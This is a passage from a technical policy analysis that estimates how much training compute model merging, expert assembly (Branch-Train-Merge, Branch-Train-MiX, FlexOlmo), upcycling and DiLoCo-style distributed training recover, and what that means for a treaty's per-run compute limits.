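| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | +1.07 | 4 |
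| TIES with Subspace Boosting | +0.36 | 4 |
| TIES | +0.13 | 3 |
| Model Stock | +0.13 | 4 |
| TSV-Merge | −2.36 | 0 |
| Iso-C | −5.36 | 0 |

Model Stock moves the base model part of the way towards the average of its fine-tuned versions, and moves it less when those versions differ more from one another. It changed the scores so little that it was hardly worth using. TSV-Merge, Iso-C and Subspace Boosting treat each layer's changes as a matrix and reshape its main directions. TSV-Merge keeps each parent's dominant directions and makes them independent of one another, Iso-C gives all directions equal strength, and Subspace Boosting strengthens the weak ones. Hitit and colleagues found that TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved the weights much further from the base than the other methods did, and they link this to the loss of performance. These methods had worked well in earlier studies in which each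 parent had a distinct task.

The researchers also report that task arithmetic beat the best parent for three of the four base models, but their figures cast doubt on this. They give the best fine-tuned version of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model a score of 54.5 per cent. Yet a quarter of the versions beat the base model, which scored 55.3, so the best must have scored higher than that. The merge of all 12 scored about 56.2 per cent, which may or may not exceed the true best. For the larger Llama model, the merge fell 0.6 points short even of the reference score the researchers used. The gain over the base model, about one percentage point, is better supported.

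### What each further expert adds

Wang and colleagues also asked how performance changes with the number of models in a merge. They fine-tuned nine experts from each of several Qwen2.5 base models, which ranged from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Five experts specialised in branches of mathematics, three in sciences and one in programming. For each number of experts they merged every possible combination, or a random sample for the largest models, and measured the loss. In total they evaluated 10,866 merged models. They fitted the results with this formula:

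expected loss = L_* + B × N^(−β) + A_0 × N^(−γ) ÷ (k + b)

Here N is the size of the base model in billions of parameters, k is the number of experts merged, and the other symbols are constants fitted to the data. L_* is the loss that would remain however large the base model is. The first two terms form a floor on the loss, which falls as the base model grows but does not depend on the number of experts. The last term is the part of the loss that merging more experts can remove. The formula accounts for over 98 per cent of the variation in the averages.

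If b is close to zero, the gain from adding the k-th expert is the last term's numerator divided by k(k − 1). The second expert removes half of the loss above the floor that a single expert leaves. The fourth removes a twelfth of that initial amount, and the eighth one fifty-sixth. For uniform averages tested on biology, the researchers' fitted values are L_* = 0.639, B = 0.620, β = 0.372, A_0 = 0.159, γ ≈ 0 and b = 0.023. For a base model with 32 billion parameters, the floor is then 0.809, and the formula predicts:

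| Experts merged | Loss above the floor | Total loss | Gain from the last expert added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.155 | 0.965 | |
| 2 | 0.079 | 0.888 | 0.077 |
| 4 | 0.039 | 0.849 | 0.013 |
| 8 | 0.020 | 0.829 | 0.003 |

The researchers explain the 1/k pattern by treating each expert's changes as a shared component plus its own deviation. When a developer averages k experts, the shared component stays the same while the deviations partly cancel, so their variance falls as 1/k. Near a good solution, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance from it, so the extra loss from the deviations also falls as 1/k. The floor is the loss of a model with only the shared component.

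On this account, adding an expert mainly reduces noise, and its training does not add to that of the others as training one model for longer would. This matters for the thousand small models that a developer could train below a treaty's reporting line, because more experts of the same kind cannot make up for a base model that is too small. With the biology values, three experts built on a 14-billion-parameter base would reach a loss of 0.923, which is lower than the 0.939 that an unlimited number of experts built on a 7-billion-parameter base would approach.

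That conclusion depends on how the researchers trained the experts. Every expert received a short fine-tuning run with the same settings, and Wang and colleagues note that longer training or better experts would shift both the floor and the last term. A regulator can use the formula to predict the benefit of adding experts, but not the effect of training each expert for much longer. The formula also assumes equal weights and describes the average over random choices of experts, while a developer would look for the best choice.

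Gains may not always level off so quickly. The researchers extended the experiment to 16 subjects on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, adding experts in Japanese, Korean, medicine and other areas. The average loss fell from 0.777 with two experts to 0.733 with four, 0.687 with eight and 0.644 with sixteen, or by about 0.044 with each doubling. The researchers say these results follow the same pattern, but if the gains had fallen as 1/k with b near zero, each doubling would have brought only half the gain of the one before. With experts this varied, gains may continue well past the five or six experts after which the nine-expert results flatten.

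The choice of method mattered less as the researchers merged more experts. At 32 billion parameters, uniform averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and DARE came within about 2 per cent of one another once the researchers had merged eight experts. Yadav and colleagues reported a similar convergence in 2024 for Google's PaLM models with up to 64 billion parameters. A regulator therefore has little reason to treat one averaging formula as more dangerous than another, at least when the parent models have distinct specialities.

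### How laboratories use averaging

Developers of large models also average weights, mostly to organise their work and to finish a training run. *Command A* (2025) describes a 111-billion-parameter model that Cohere built partly by merging. Cohere first trained one model to follow instructions, then made six experts from it, for programming, safety, document retrieval, mathematics, multilingual tasks and long texts, and averaged them. From this average it trained six more experts with methods based on preferences and rewards, and averaged those. It then trained the result further to improve its style and repair flaws that merging had introduced.

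Cohere searched by hand for each expert's share of the merge. More complex methods, such as task arithmetic, brought no significant improvement. The strongest experts did not always make the best merge. Some experts damaged the abilities of others when merged, sometimes because of small differences in formatting. Cohere found these conflicts by leaving out one expert at a time, and reduced them by training each expert on some data from other fields. It concluded that consistency between experts mattered more than the best possible performance from each.

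Cohere reports that its merged model scored within a few percentage points of its mathematics expert on most reasoning tests. This is better than the five-way Llama merge did, possibly because Cohere prepared the parent models carefully. Cohere merged models mainly so that separate teams could work on different abilities at the same time. It does not report training a single model on all the experts' data with the same compute, so its results cannot show how much compute the merge recovered.

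Cohere also points out that an average of averages is a weighted average of the original models. So if hobbyists repeatedly average one another's merges without any training in between, a single weighted average of the original models could produce the same result, even after ten generations.

Developers also apply the same arithmetic to the latest checkpoints of a single run. In the version that *Extra-Merge* (2026) uses as its baseline, each of the n checkpoints has equal weight and they are τ steps apart:

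W = (W_t + W_(t−τ) + … + W_(t−(n−1)τ)) ÷ n

Because each training step uses only a small sample of the data, the weights jump around a good solution, and averaging smooths out the jumps. Developers usually get a similar effect by making the steps smaller towards the end of the run. *WSM* (2025) shows how the two methods are mathematically connected and replaces the smaller steps with averaging. *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports consistent gains from averaging during the stable part of a run, before the steps shrink.

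Recent model developers differ on how much averaging checkpoints adds. The released A.X K2 base model averages the last six pre-training checkpoints, saved about 1.6 billion tokens apart, with more weight on the later ones. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the average as consistently stronger than any of the six alone. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compares 22 such averages with the single checkpoint its developers had already chosen. They found a trade-off and did not regard averaging as a decisive source of extra capability.

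### Estimating the recovery ratio

For most merges of fine-tuned models, the recovery ratio is close to 1 whether or not merging achieves anything. Wang and colleagues trained nine experts from each base model on at most about 7.7 billion tokens in total, assuming every training example had the maximum length. If the base model had trained on even a trillion tokens, it would account for over 99 per cent of the compute in the lineage, and a merged model that merely matched it would have a recovery ratio above 0.99.

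A regulator should therefore compare the ratio with the largest parent's share of the once-only count. If the ratio is no higher than this share, merging has added nothing to the largest parent. For two lightly fine-tuned copies of a 70-billion-parameter model, the share is over 0.9999, so the compute count can reflect almost no gain from merging.

One could instead calculate a ratio for fine-tuning alone, dividing the compute of a single fine-tuning run that matches the merged model by the total fine-tuning compute of the parents. Wang and colleagues come close to making this comparison. They trained models on all nine subjects at once and say that merging approaches the performance of these models, which suggests a ratio below 1 but perhaps not far below. However, they chart the results as normalised losses, which cannot be converted into compute. They also describe the chip time needed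 for merging as negligible, at 1.1 to 1.4 hours per method for all base model sizes combined. That figure leaves out the training of the experts, as an added-compute rule would.

The best data for the full ratio come from Li and colleagues' Branch-Train-Merge experiments, which included single models trained with the same total compute. At 1.3 billion parameters, the perplexities of 18.0 for the equal average and 14.2 for the single model correspond to losses of 2.890 and 2.653. The scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use to assess fine-tuning then gives a rough recovery ratio:

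(2.653 ÷ 2.890)^(1/0.15) ≈ 0.57

The same calculation gives 0.54 for the 750-million-parameter models, 0.63 for the 350-million and 0.18 for the 125-million. These figures are probably too high, because some prediction error remains however long a model trains, so closing a gap in loss takes more compute than this formula implies. A cruder check is to compare model sizes. The average of the 350-million-parameter experts had a perplexity of 19.9, the same as a single model with 125 million parameters. If the developers trained both sizes on equal amounts of text, the ratio was 125/350, or about 0.36.

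Each expert in these experiments had used 0.56 of the total compute, counting the seed, so the equal average was about as good as a single run with one expert's compute, or worse. The proportions are similar in the earlier example of ten copies of one seed, which had a once-only count of 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If ratios between 0.36 and 0.63 carried over, the merged model would match a single run of between 6.5 × 10^23 and 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The top of that range is slightly above the MIRI draft's limit.

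The ratio is higher if the developer cares about only one field. For Li and colleagues' averages weighted separately for each field, the same formula gives about 1.16 at 1.3 billion parameters. That overstates the benefit of merging, because the single model had to cover all eight fields with one set of weights. Comparing each average with a single run aimed at the same field would be fairer. A regulator could not safely rely on the equal average's low ratio when judging a dangerous speciality.

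| Models averaged | Largest parent's share of the once-only count | Recovery ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated models of equal compute | 0.1 | close to 0 |
| Eight experts, with half the compute in a shared seed | 0.56 | about 0.36 to 0.63 for the three larger sizes |
| Two lightly fine-tuned copies of a 70-billion-parameter model | over 0.9999 | about 1 if merging does no harm |
| Checkpoints from the end of one run | about 1 | about 1, or slightly more |

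The second row matters most for a treaty because it covers cases where the experts' own training is a large part of the total compute, but it also has the weakest evidence. Li and colleagues' largest models had 1.3 billion parameters, and none of the 2025 and 2026 studies above repeats their comparison at a larger size. The newer studies mostly merge models after brief fine-tuning or average checkpoints from a single run. To set a ratio for averages of substantially trained experts, a regulator would need new experiments in which developers train a seed model and several long-running experts, then compare the experts' average with a single model trained with the same total compute.

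## How much capability assembling experts into a larger model recovers

Averaging dilutes the experts' skills because it combines them all into one set of weights. A developer can avoid this by keeping the experts separate inside a larger model. In several experiments, models assembled this way did about as well as a single model trained with the same total compute, and sometimes better. But they are much larger than any of their experts and cost more to run.

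### Branch-Train-Merge

The averages that Li and colleagues measured in 2022 were a side experiment to their main method, Branch-Train-Merge, which keeps every expert intact. The developer copies the seed model once for each domain (the branch step) and trains each copy on its own domain. The copies exchange nothing during training, so the developer can train them at different times, including one after another on the same chips. In the merge step, the developer adds the finished experts to a collection. The developer can then repeat the cycle with new domains, starting each new expert from an average of the existing ones, weighted toward the most relevant.

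The collection works as an ensemble. Each expert gets a weight that depends on how well it predicted the text so far, according to Bayes' rule:

weight of expert j = p(text | j) × p(j) ÷ [p(text | 1) × p(1) + … + p(text | n) × p(n)]

Here p(text | j) is the probability that expert j assigned to the text so far, and p(j) is the expert's initial weight, before any text. Suppose a legal expert and a medical expert start with equal weights, and the legal expert assigned the text three times the probability the medical expert did. Their weights become 0.75 and 0.25. If the legal expert then gives the word "court" a probability of 0.4 and the medical expert gives it 0.04, the ensemble's probability is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.31.

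The table compares ensembles of eight experts with other models trained for the same number of steps. Half the training went to the seed model. The scores are average perplexity over 16 domains, including eight that none of the models had trained on.

| Perplexity, by size of each expert | 125 million parameters | 350 million | 750 million | 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single dense model | 22.5 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 16.3 |
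| DEMix (domain experts trained together in one run) | 20.8 | 17.5 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Ensemble of models trained on random splits of the text | 24.7 | 21.5 | 19.2 | 18.9 |
| Branch-Train-Merge ensemble | 19.8 | 16.7 | 15.0 | 14.6 |

The comparison slightly favours the ensemble, because the researchers set its starting weights using 100 sample passages from each test domain. But specialisation clearly mattered. When they pooled the text and divided it at random, the ensemble did worse than the single dense model at every size, perhaps because its members made the same mistakes. Developers who train ten general models on similar text would therefore probably gain little from running them together.

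Averaging the experts lost much of the gain. On the eight unfamiliar domains, an equal average of the largest experts had a perplexity of 19.5, compared with 18.4 for the dense model and 16.3 for the ensemble. But averages weighted for each domain beat the dense model at the three larger sizes.

Li and colleagues then added experts in four batches until they had 64, each with 350 million parameters. This ensemble performed about as well as a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the same 64 domains. The experts took 2,565 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) to train, and the dense model took 6,144, which the researchers round to 2.5 times as much compute.

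A treaty would count operations rather than hours, and the saving in operations was probably smaller than the saving in hours, because chips that train separate experts spend less time waiting for one another. In the eight-expert experiments, experts of these two sizes completed 23 and 33 per cent more steps per second than dense models did. If the speed-up was similar here, the ensemble used slightly more than half as many operations as the dense model.

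### How the recovery ratio can exceed one

The scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use gives a rough recovery ratio for the eight-expert ensemble at 1.3 billion parameters. Its loss is ln 14.6 = 2.681, and the dense model's is ln 16.3 = 2.791:

(2.791 ÷ 2.681)^(1/0.15) ≈ 1.3

The other three sizes give values between 1.27 and 1.35. The formula leaves out the error that no amount of training removes, so these figures are probably too low.

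A ratio above 1 is possible because using separate experts adds parameters without adding training compute. Training compute depends on how many parameters process each token, and during training each expert processes only its own domain's text. Eight experts with 1.3 billion parameters each therefore take no more compute to train than one model of that size trained on all the text. Together the experts have 10.4 billion parameters to store what they learn, and text from one domain cannot overwrite what an expert learned from another.

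The ratio also depends on which single run a regulator uses for comparison. DEMix trained its domain experts together and outperformed the dense model at the same budget. Against DEMix, the ratio at 1.3 billion parameters falls to about 1.2. Most of the apparent gain from merging may come from the sparse architecture, which a developer could also use in a single run.

The additional parameters increase the compute needed to use the model. Running all eight experts takes about 2.1 × 10^10 operations per token, eight times as many as the dense model needs. Operators can reduce this by running only the experts with the highest weights. With 64 experts, running the top eight worked almost as well as running all of them.

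The most worrying result for a limit on individual runs comes from experts trained with no seed phase. At 1.3 billion parameters, their ensemble had a perplexity of 15.6, still better than the dense model's 16.3, although each expert had used only an eighth of the total compute. That corresponds to a ratio of about 1.1. If that ratio held at larger scale, eight specialists trained just under a limit of 10^24 FLOP would match a dense run of more than 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which the limit would forbid. This extrapolates a long way from small models, and at 350 million parameters the ensemble without a seed did slightly worse than the dense model on unfamiliar domains.

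### Branch-Train-MiX

An ensemble is awkward to develop further because it has no single network to fine-tune. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, trained experts in the same way but then built them into one MoE network. In each layer of a transformer, a feedforward block follows the attention part and processes each token separately. The researchers kept every expert's feedforward blocks and placed them side by side. They averaged the attention layers and everything else, on the assumption that these are less specialised. For a token represented by x, each combined layer computes:

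output = g_1(x) × FF_1(x) + … + g_n(x) × FF_n(x)

FF_i is the feedforward block from expert i, and g_i is the weight that the router gives it. The router keeps the two highest weights and sets the others to zero, so only two blocks run for each token. The router starts untrained, and the averaged layers don't yet work well with the blocks around them, so the developer must train the whole network on text from all the domains.

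The seed was Meta's Llama-2 7B. Three copies were trained further on mathematics (201 billion tokens), code (210 billion) and Wikipedia (42 billion), and a fourth was left unchanged as a generalist. Joint training then used 80 billion tokens. The table gives the results in per cent and estimates of the training operations each model required beyond those used for the seed. The average covers 12 tests, including five of everyday reasoning.

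| Model | Added FLOP | Maths | Code | Knowledge | Reasoning | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B (the seed) | 0 | 8.6 | 16.8 | 37.4 | 63.3 | 46.1 | 40.7 |
| Llama-2 13B | separate run | 16.3 | 24.5 | 40.0 | 66.1 | 52.8 | 45.4 |
| CodeLlama 7B (code specialist) | not estimated | 8.1 | 36.3 | 22.2 | 56.6 | 38.6 | 37.9 |
| Llemma 7B (maths specialist) | not estimated | 28.0 | 33.5 | 17.2 | 38.8 | 33.5 | 32.1 |
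| Dense model, same data | 2.2 × 10^22 | 18.3 | 25.8 | 39.6 | 63.3 | 49.8 | 44.5 |
| Upcycled, same data | 3.5 × 10^22 | 28.1 | 34.7 | 34.0 | 62.3 | 51.1 | 46.3 |
| Upcycled, similar chip time | 1.7 × 10^22 | 28.2 | 30.7 | 41.3 | 62.9 | 52.1 | 47.3 |
| Branch-Train-Merge, one expert | 1.9 × 10^22 | 21.3 | 36.4 | 26.5 | 61.0 | 44.3 | 43.1 |
| Branch-Train-Merge, two experts | 1.9 × 10^22 | 21.5 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 61.2 | 44.3 | 43.4 |
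| Branch-Train-MiX, one expert per token | 2.5 × 10^22 | 26.4 | 31.5 | 40.1 | 63.7 | 53.2 | 47.3 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, two experts per token | 2.4 × 10^22 | 27.4 | 34.0 | 41.0 | 63.5 | 52.5 | 47.9 |

The assembled model beat the dense model trained on the same data by 3.4 points. It also beat Llama-2 13B, which took about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP to train, compared with about 1.1 × 10^23 for the assembled model and all the models it was built from. But Llama-2 13B had no extra training on mathematics and code, so this comparison partly reflects the choice of training data.

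A better comparison is with the upcycled model trained for a similar amount of chip time, which is also an MoE network. The assembled model scored 47.9 and the upcycled one 47.3. Sukhbaatar and colleagues consider this a small win for their method, which took 926 GPU-days instead of 1,007. But their method looks less efficient when compute is counted in operations, because the upcycled model nearly matched its score with about 30 per cent fewer added FLOP. This suggests a ratio of around 0.7 or somewhat more for the added compute alone. The evidence is noisy, since the other upcycled model used twice as many added FLOP and scored lower, apparently because it received its data in a different order and mixture.

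### The compute used in joint training

With two experts per token, 11.1 billion parameters are active. Joint training therefore took about:

6 × (1.11 × 10^10) × (8 × 10^10) ≈ 5.3 × 10^21 FLOP

This is about half the MIRI draft's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP and a nineteenth of its post-training cap of 10^23. Each of the three expert runs also used less than 10^22 FLOP, the largest using 8.8 × 10^21. A developer who started from an existing seed could therefore follow the entire recipe without reporting anything, while a single run using the same 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP would need approval.

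In the earlier example, a 30-billion-parameter seed took 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, and each of the ten experts made from it took another 10^23. Assembled in the same proportions as Sukhbaatar and colleagues' network, they would form a model with about 50 billion active parameters. Joint training on 80 billion tokens would take 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which a developer would have to report but is well under the post-training cap. If joint training had to grow in proportion to the experts' own training, it would take about 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP, almost three times the cap. It would then matter a great deal whether the cap applies to a newly assembled network, which the draft leaves unclear.

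A tight cap on joint training would weaken assembled models but not prevent them. A version trained without load balancing (a training rule that spreads tokens among the experts) averaged 34.6 on five tests after 10 billion tokens of joint training and 37.3 after 80 billion. Freezing the experts' feedforward blocks during a short round of joint training made little difference, so the experts had already learned most of what they contributed.

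The router may also underuse an expert. Without load balancing, it used the mathematics expert heavily and the code expert hardly at all. After the same short joint training, the model scored 19.5 per cent on a programming test, compared with 27.4 per cent with load balancing. A summed-parent rule would count the code expert's training in full in both cases.

### Experts trained by separate owners

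Branch-Train-MiX's joint training requires access to every expert's data. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) removed this requirement so that organisations with confidential data could contribute experts without sharing the data. Each data owner starts from the same public model and builds a small MoE network with two feedforward blocks per layer, both copied from that model. The owner then freezes one copy and the attention layers, and trains the other copy on its own data. Because every expert is trained alongside the same frozen model, the experts can also work together.

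Each owner also trains the part of the router that recognises text suited to its expert. Whoever assembles the model stacks these parts into one router, which they can optionally tune on public text. They can also remove an expert later without retraining the rest.

In a test with the public model and experts in mathematics, educational text and code, the average scores were:

| Model | Average score |
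|---|---|
| Public model alone | 36.9 |
| Equal average of the weights | 39.6 |
| Branch-Train-MiX, with joint training on public text only | 40.0 |
| Branch-Train-Merge ensemble | 43.4 |
| FlexOlmo without router tuning | 46.7 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 |
| Single MoE run on all the data, same training compute | 46.3 |
| Single MoE run on all the data, twice the training compute | 51.5 |

FlexOlmo scored between the two single runs. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, it matched a run with about 1.2 times the compute used after the public model was trained. The public model had trained on a trillion tokens and each expert on only 50 billion more, so the ratio would be barely above 1 if the public model's training were included.

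The version without router tuning is a problem for rules that depend on a final training run, because it has none. As with plain averaging, combining the experts involves no training, yet the result outscored a model trained in a single run with the same compute.

FlexOlmo covers continued pre-training, but developers usually give a model its most useful skills later. In *Train Separately, Merge Together*, Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) extended the approach to these later stages. They started from a finished 7-billion-parameter chat model and trained experts in mathematics, code, tool use and safety. The mathematics and code experts received mid-training (a long run on text from one domain), then fine-tuning on examples, then reinforcement learning. The tool-use and safety experts received only fine-tuning. Freezing the shared layers throughout, as FlexOlmo does, did not work,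 so the researchers unfroze more of them at each stage and averaged the experts' versions of these layers. They then trained only the router, using 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Overall | Maths | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| The specialist for each subject | does not apply | 55.8 | 50.4 | 46.4 | 94.6 |
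| Assembled model | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
| Branch-Train-MiX | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 |
| Weight average, experts without mid-training | 36.9 | 32.9 | 25.1 | 19.7 | 78.5 |
| Weight average, experts with mid-training | 6.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 19.7 | 9.1 |
| Dense model retrained on everything, with mid-training | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |

The assembled model kept almost all of each specialist's skill, and adding experts one at a time did little harm to the earlier ones. Averaging the weights failed completely after mid-training, probably because the experts had moved too far apart, so results from averaging briefly fine-tuned models may not apply to heavily trained ones. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) likewise found that no mixing proportion recovered all the skills of narrowly trained experts at once. Averaging worked better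 when each expert trained on a mixture of goals, but such experts are less specialised.

The fully retrained dense model still scored 1.4 points higher overall than the assembled one, and almost ten points higher on code. Morrison and colleagues did not match the two models' compute, so the scores don't give a recovery ratio. They emphasise that the assembled model takes less training to update. To improve one skill, a developer retrains one expert and the router, while the dense model needs another run on all the data.

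### What it costs to run an assembled model

Each MoE model's total size below is less than the sum of its experts' sizes because the experts share attention layers. The figures for the third MoE model are estimates based on the sizes of the FlexOlmo models.

| Assembled model | Size of one expert | Total parameters | Active parameters per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-Train-Merge, eight experts | 1.3 billion | 10.4 billion | 10.4 billion |
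| Branch-Train-Merge, best eight of 64 | 350 million | 22.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
| Branch-Train-MiX, four experts | 7 billion | 19.7 billion | 11.1 billion |
| FlexOlmo, eight experts | 7 billion | 37 billion | 20 billion |
| Morrison and colleagues' model, five experts | 7 billion | about 25 billion | about 25 billion |

In a larger test, Shi and colleagues built a three-expert model from a checkpoint already trained on 4 trillion tokens. It averaged 52.8 per cent, compared with 49.8 for a dense model continued from the same checkpoint with equal training compute, but it took 2.5 times as many operations to run. Training thresholds don't count these extra operations, though they would matter to someone with few chips.

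Running fewer experts reduces compute but sometimes lowers performance. Morrison and colleagues' model scored 48.2 with four of its five experts active but only 36.8 with three. But FlexOlmo's scores on a general knowledge test stopped improving once four of its eight experts were active.

It may be possible to shrink the experts instead. In *FlexMoRE*, Pirchert, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) calculated how existing FlexOlmo experts differed from the public model. They replaced each difference with a compact approximation called a low-rank adapter, which required no training. The model shrank from 33.27 to 10.75 billion parameters, and its average score rose from 45.46 to 47.18. They chose the best size for each adapter using the same tests, so some of that rise may be luck. The adapters had to be larger for tests that relied on reasoning than for tests of knowledge. After compression, a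 regulator cannot infer the compute behind an assembled model from its size, because the model's lineage still includes every operation used to train the original experts.

### Upcycling

Upcycling also produces an MoE network, but all its experts start as copies of one dense model's feedforward blocks. The copies are identical at first, so the network gives the same output as the dense model whichever copies the router chooses.

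Copying a block eight times adds no training compute, because every copy comes from the same training run. Eight separately trained experts would contain the results of eight runs. Upcycling can therefore add a later run's compute to an earlier run's, but it cannot pool runs that took place in parallel. If a dense run and the upcycled run that follows each use 9 × 10^23 FLOP, counting each run once gives a total of 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

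*Sparse Upcycling* (Komatsuzaki, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method for language and image models. After additional training with about half the dense model's original compute, the upcycled models clearly outperformed the dense ones. They also outperformed MoE models trained from scratch with all of the dense model's original compute. Including the dense model's training, an upcycled model had used about 1.5 times that compute, so these results imply a recovery ratio above two thirds.

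Later experiments disagreed about how long this advantage lasts. Liew, Kato and Takase (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*, tried to explain why. They trained dense models with up to 1 billion parameters and upcycled them into MoE models with up to 7 billion in total. If the dense model trained on D_1 tokens and the upcycled model on a further D_2, the loss for a given model size followed:

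loss = A × D_1^(−α_1) × D_2^(−α_2 + α_3 × log D_1) + E

A, E and the three exponents are positive constants fitted to the data. More dense training gives the upcycled model a better start, but the α_3 term then makes it improve more slowly. With the researchers' values for a network with eight experts and two active, the exponent on D_2 falls from about 0.067 after 10 billion dense tokens to 0.064 after 300 billion. The researchers think this happens because the copies of a heavily trained block are already near a good solution, which makes it harder for them to specialise.

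The researchers also calculated a break-even point, D*, at which the dense run saves no MoE training: an MoE model trained from scratch on D* tokens does as well as one trained on D* tokens as a dense model and another D* after upcycling. For dense models with 1 billion parameters, D* is only about 4 billion tokens, and it falls as models grow. The upcycled model uses about 1.75 times as many parameters per token as the dense one, so the recovery ratio at break-even is 1.75 ÷ (1 + 1.75), or about 0.64.

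Liew and colleagues conclude that upcycling makes sense when a dense model already exists and the budget for further training is small. A developer with no existing model does better to train the final architecture from the start. But if a limit on individual runs made the efficient single run illegal, the developer might accept a ratio of 0.64.

Longer training may also reduce the advantage of separately trained experts over identical copies. *Sparse Upcycling: Inference Inefficient Finetuning* (2024), a later paper on the same method, cites a finding to this effect by Wei and colleagues. If the advantage shrinks, assembly saves less compute, but it still lets a developer spread the early training over several smaller runs.

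### Results at larger scale

Upcycling has a better record than assembly with large models. Liew and colleagues cite two 2024 projects that used it to train large MoE networks, while the assembly experiments described here used experts with at most 7 billion parameters. The largest lineage described in enough detail to estimate its compute is Shi and colleagues' three-expert model, whose 4 trillion tokens of pre-training took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixth of the MIRI draft's limit. The experts' own training was a small part of that total.

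These experiments do not show whether frontier developers already assemble models in this way, since a company can combine experts internally without publishing the method. They also do not show how well assembly works when each expert has used a large share of the compute, except in models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, which only Li and colleagues tested. Their ensemble's estimated recovery ratio stayed at about 1.3 while the experts grew tenfold in size. That is some reason to expect a similar ratio in larger models, although experts with 30 billion parameters would be about 23 times as large as the largest tested.

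## Where one distributed training run ends and separate merged runs begin

In the merges discussed so far, the parent models finished training before anyone combined them. Developers also average weights during training when they spread a run over machines in different places, and may do so thousands of times or only once. A treaty that limits each training run, as the MIRI draft does, therefore has to distinguish one distributed run from several runs merged afterwards.

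### Local SGD and DiLoCo

An ordinary large run uses data-parallel training, in which many groups of chips each hold an identical copy of the model. At every step, each group calculates corrections to the parameters from its own share of the data, the groups average their corrections, and all copies make the same update. The groups need very fast connections because at every step they exchange about as much data as the model contains.

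Local SGD makes the exchanges less frequent. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the basic method of training on one small sample of data after another. Each worker, a group of chips with its own copy of the model, takes H steps alone, where H is the synchronization interval. The workers then average their weights and continue from the average.

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, adapted local SGD to language models at Google DeepMind. The name is short for distributed low-communication training. All k workers start a round from the shared weights θ, and after H steps worker i has reached θ_i. An outer optimizer, a second update rule that runs only when the workers combine, then calculates the new shared weights:

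Δ = [(θ − θ_1) + (θ − θ_2) + … + (θ − θ_k)] ÷ k

v_new = μ × v_old + Δ

θ_new = θ − η × (Δ + μ × v_new)

Δ is the workers' average change with its sign reversed. The momentum v is a sum of the changes from earlier rounds in which older changes count less. It keeps the weights moving in a consistent direction. Douillard and colleagues set η to 0.7 and μ to 0.9.

If η is 1 and μ is 0, the rule gives the uniform average of the workers' weights. Suppose a parameter starts at 1.0 and two workers move it to 0.8 and 0.6. Plain averaging gives 0.7, while DiLoCo's first round gives 1 − 0.7 × (0.3 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.601, because momentum carries the parameter past the average. A single round of DiLoCo is therefore task arithmetic with a scaling factor of 1.33/k.

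Douillard and colleagues describe two extremes of their method. It becomes a model soup with one round of plain averaging, and data-parallel training with H = 1 and ordinary SGD. The 2020 survey *Communication optimization strategies for distributed deep neural network training* likewise places periodic averaging between synchronizing at every step and averaging once at the end.

### From 100,000 combinations to one

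The table shows a run of 100,000 steps for a model with 10 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, one copy of the weights is 20 gigabytes. Each worker sends that much every time the workers combine their weights, and receives a similar amount.

| Steps between combinations (H) | Combinations | Data each worker sends | Usual description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 2,000,000 GB | data-parallel training |
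| 500 | 200 | 4,000 GB | DiLoCo |
| 10,000 | 10 | 200 GB | no settled name |
| 100,000 | 1 | 20 GB | a merge of separately trained models |

The training compute is the same in every row. If ten workers use 9 × 10^23 FLOP each, the first row is a single run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which the MIRI draft forbids, while the last row looks like ten permitted runs followed by averaging. Only a rule that limits individual runs needs a boundary between runs, because the once-only count includes each worker's steps exactly once and comes to 9 × 10^24 FLOP in every row.

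The amount of data exchanged is a poor guide to whether training is one distributed run or several merged ones, because developers can compress what they send. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026, MIRI) describes Covenant-72B, a language model that independent participants trained over the internet, compressing their exchanges 146-fold with negligible loss of quality. With that much compression, 200 merges would take about 27 gigabytes per worker, not much more than one uncompressed merge.

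### How quality changes with the interval

The original DiLoCo experiments used small models of 60 to 400 million parameters. In the main test, eight workers continued training a 150-million-parameter model for 64,000 steps and combined their weights every 500 steps. The result had a perplexity of 15.02, slightly better than the 15.30 of a data-parallel run with the same compute. But a run that used the same compute for eight times as many updates reached 14.72, so the workers' independence did make the result worse. Combining every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent. The researchers tried intervals of up to 2,000 steps, at which the workers still combined their weights 32 times.

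Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, extended the tests to 10 billion parameters, mostly with H = 30. They report losses, which their own scaling law can convert into compute. They trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so compute grew with the square of model size, and in ordinary training the loss fell in proportion to size^(−0.0953). For a distributed run and an ordinary run with equal compute, this gives:

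recovery ratio ≈ (loss of ordinary run ÷ loss of distributed run)^(2/0.0953)

For eight workers and 2.4 billion parameters, that is (2.326 ÷ 2.351)^21, or about 0.80.

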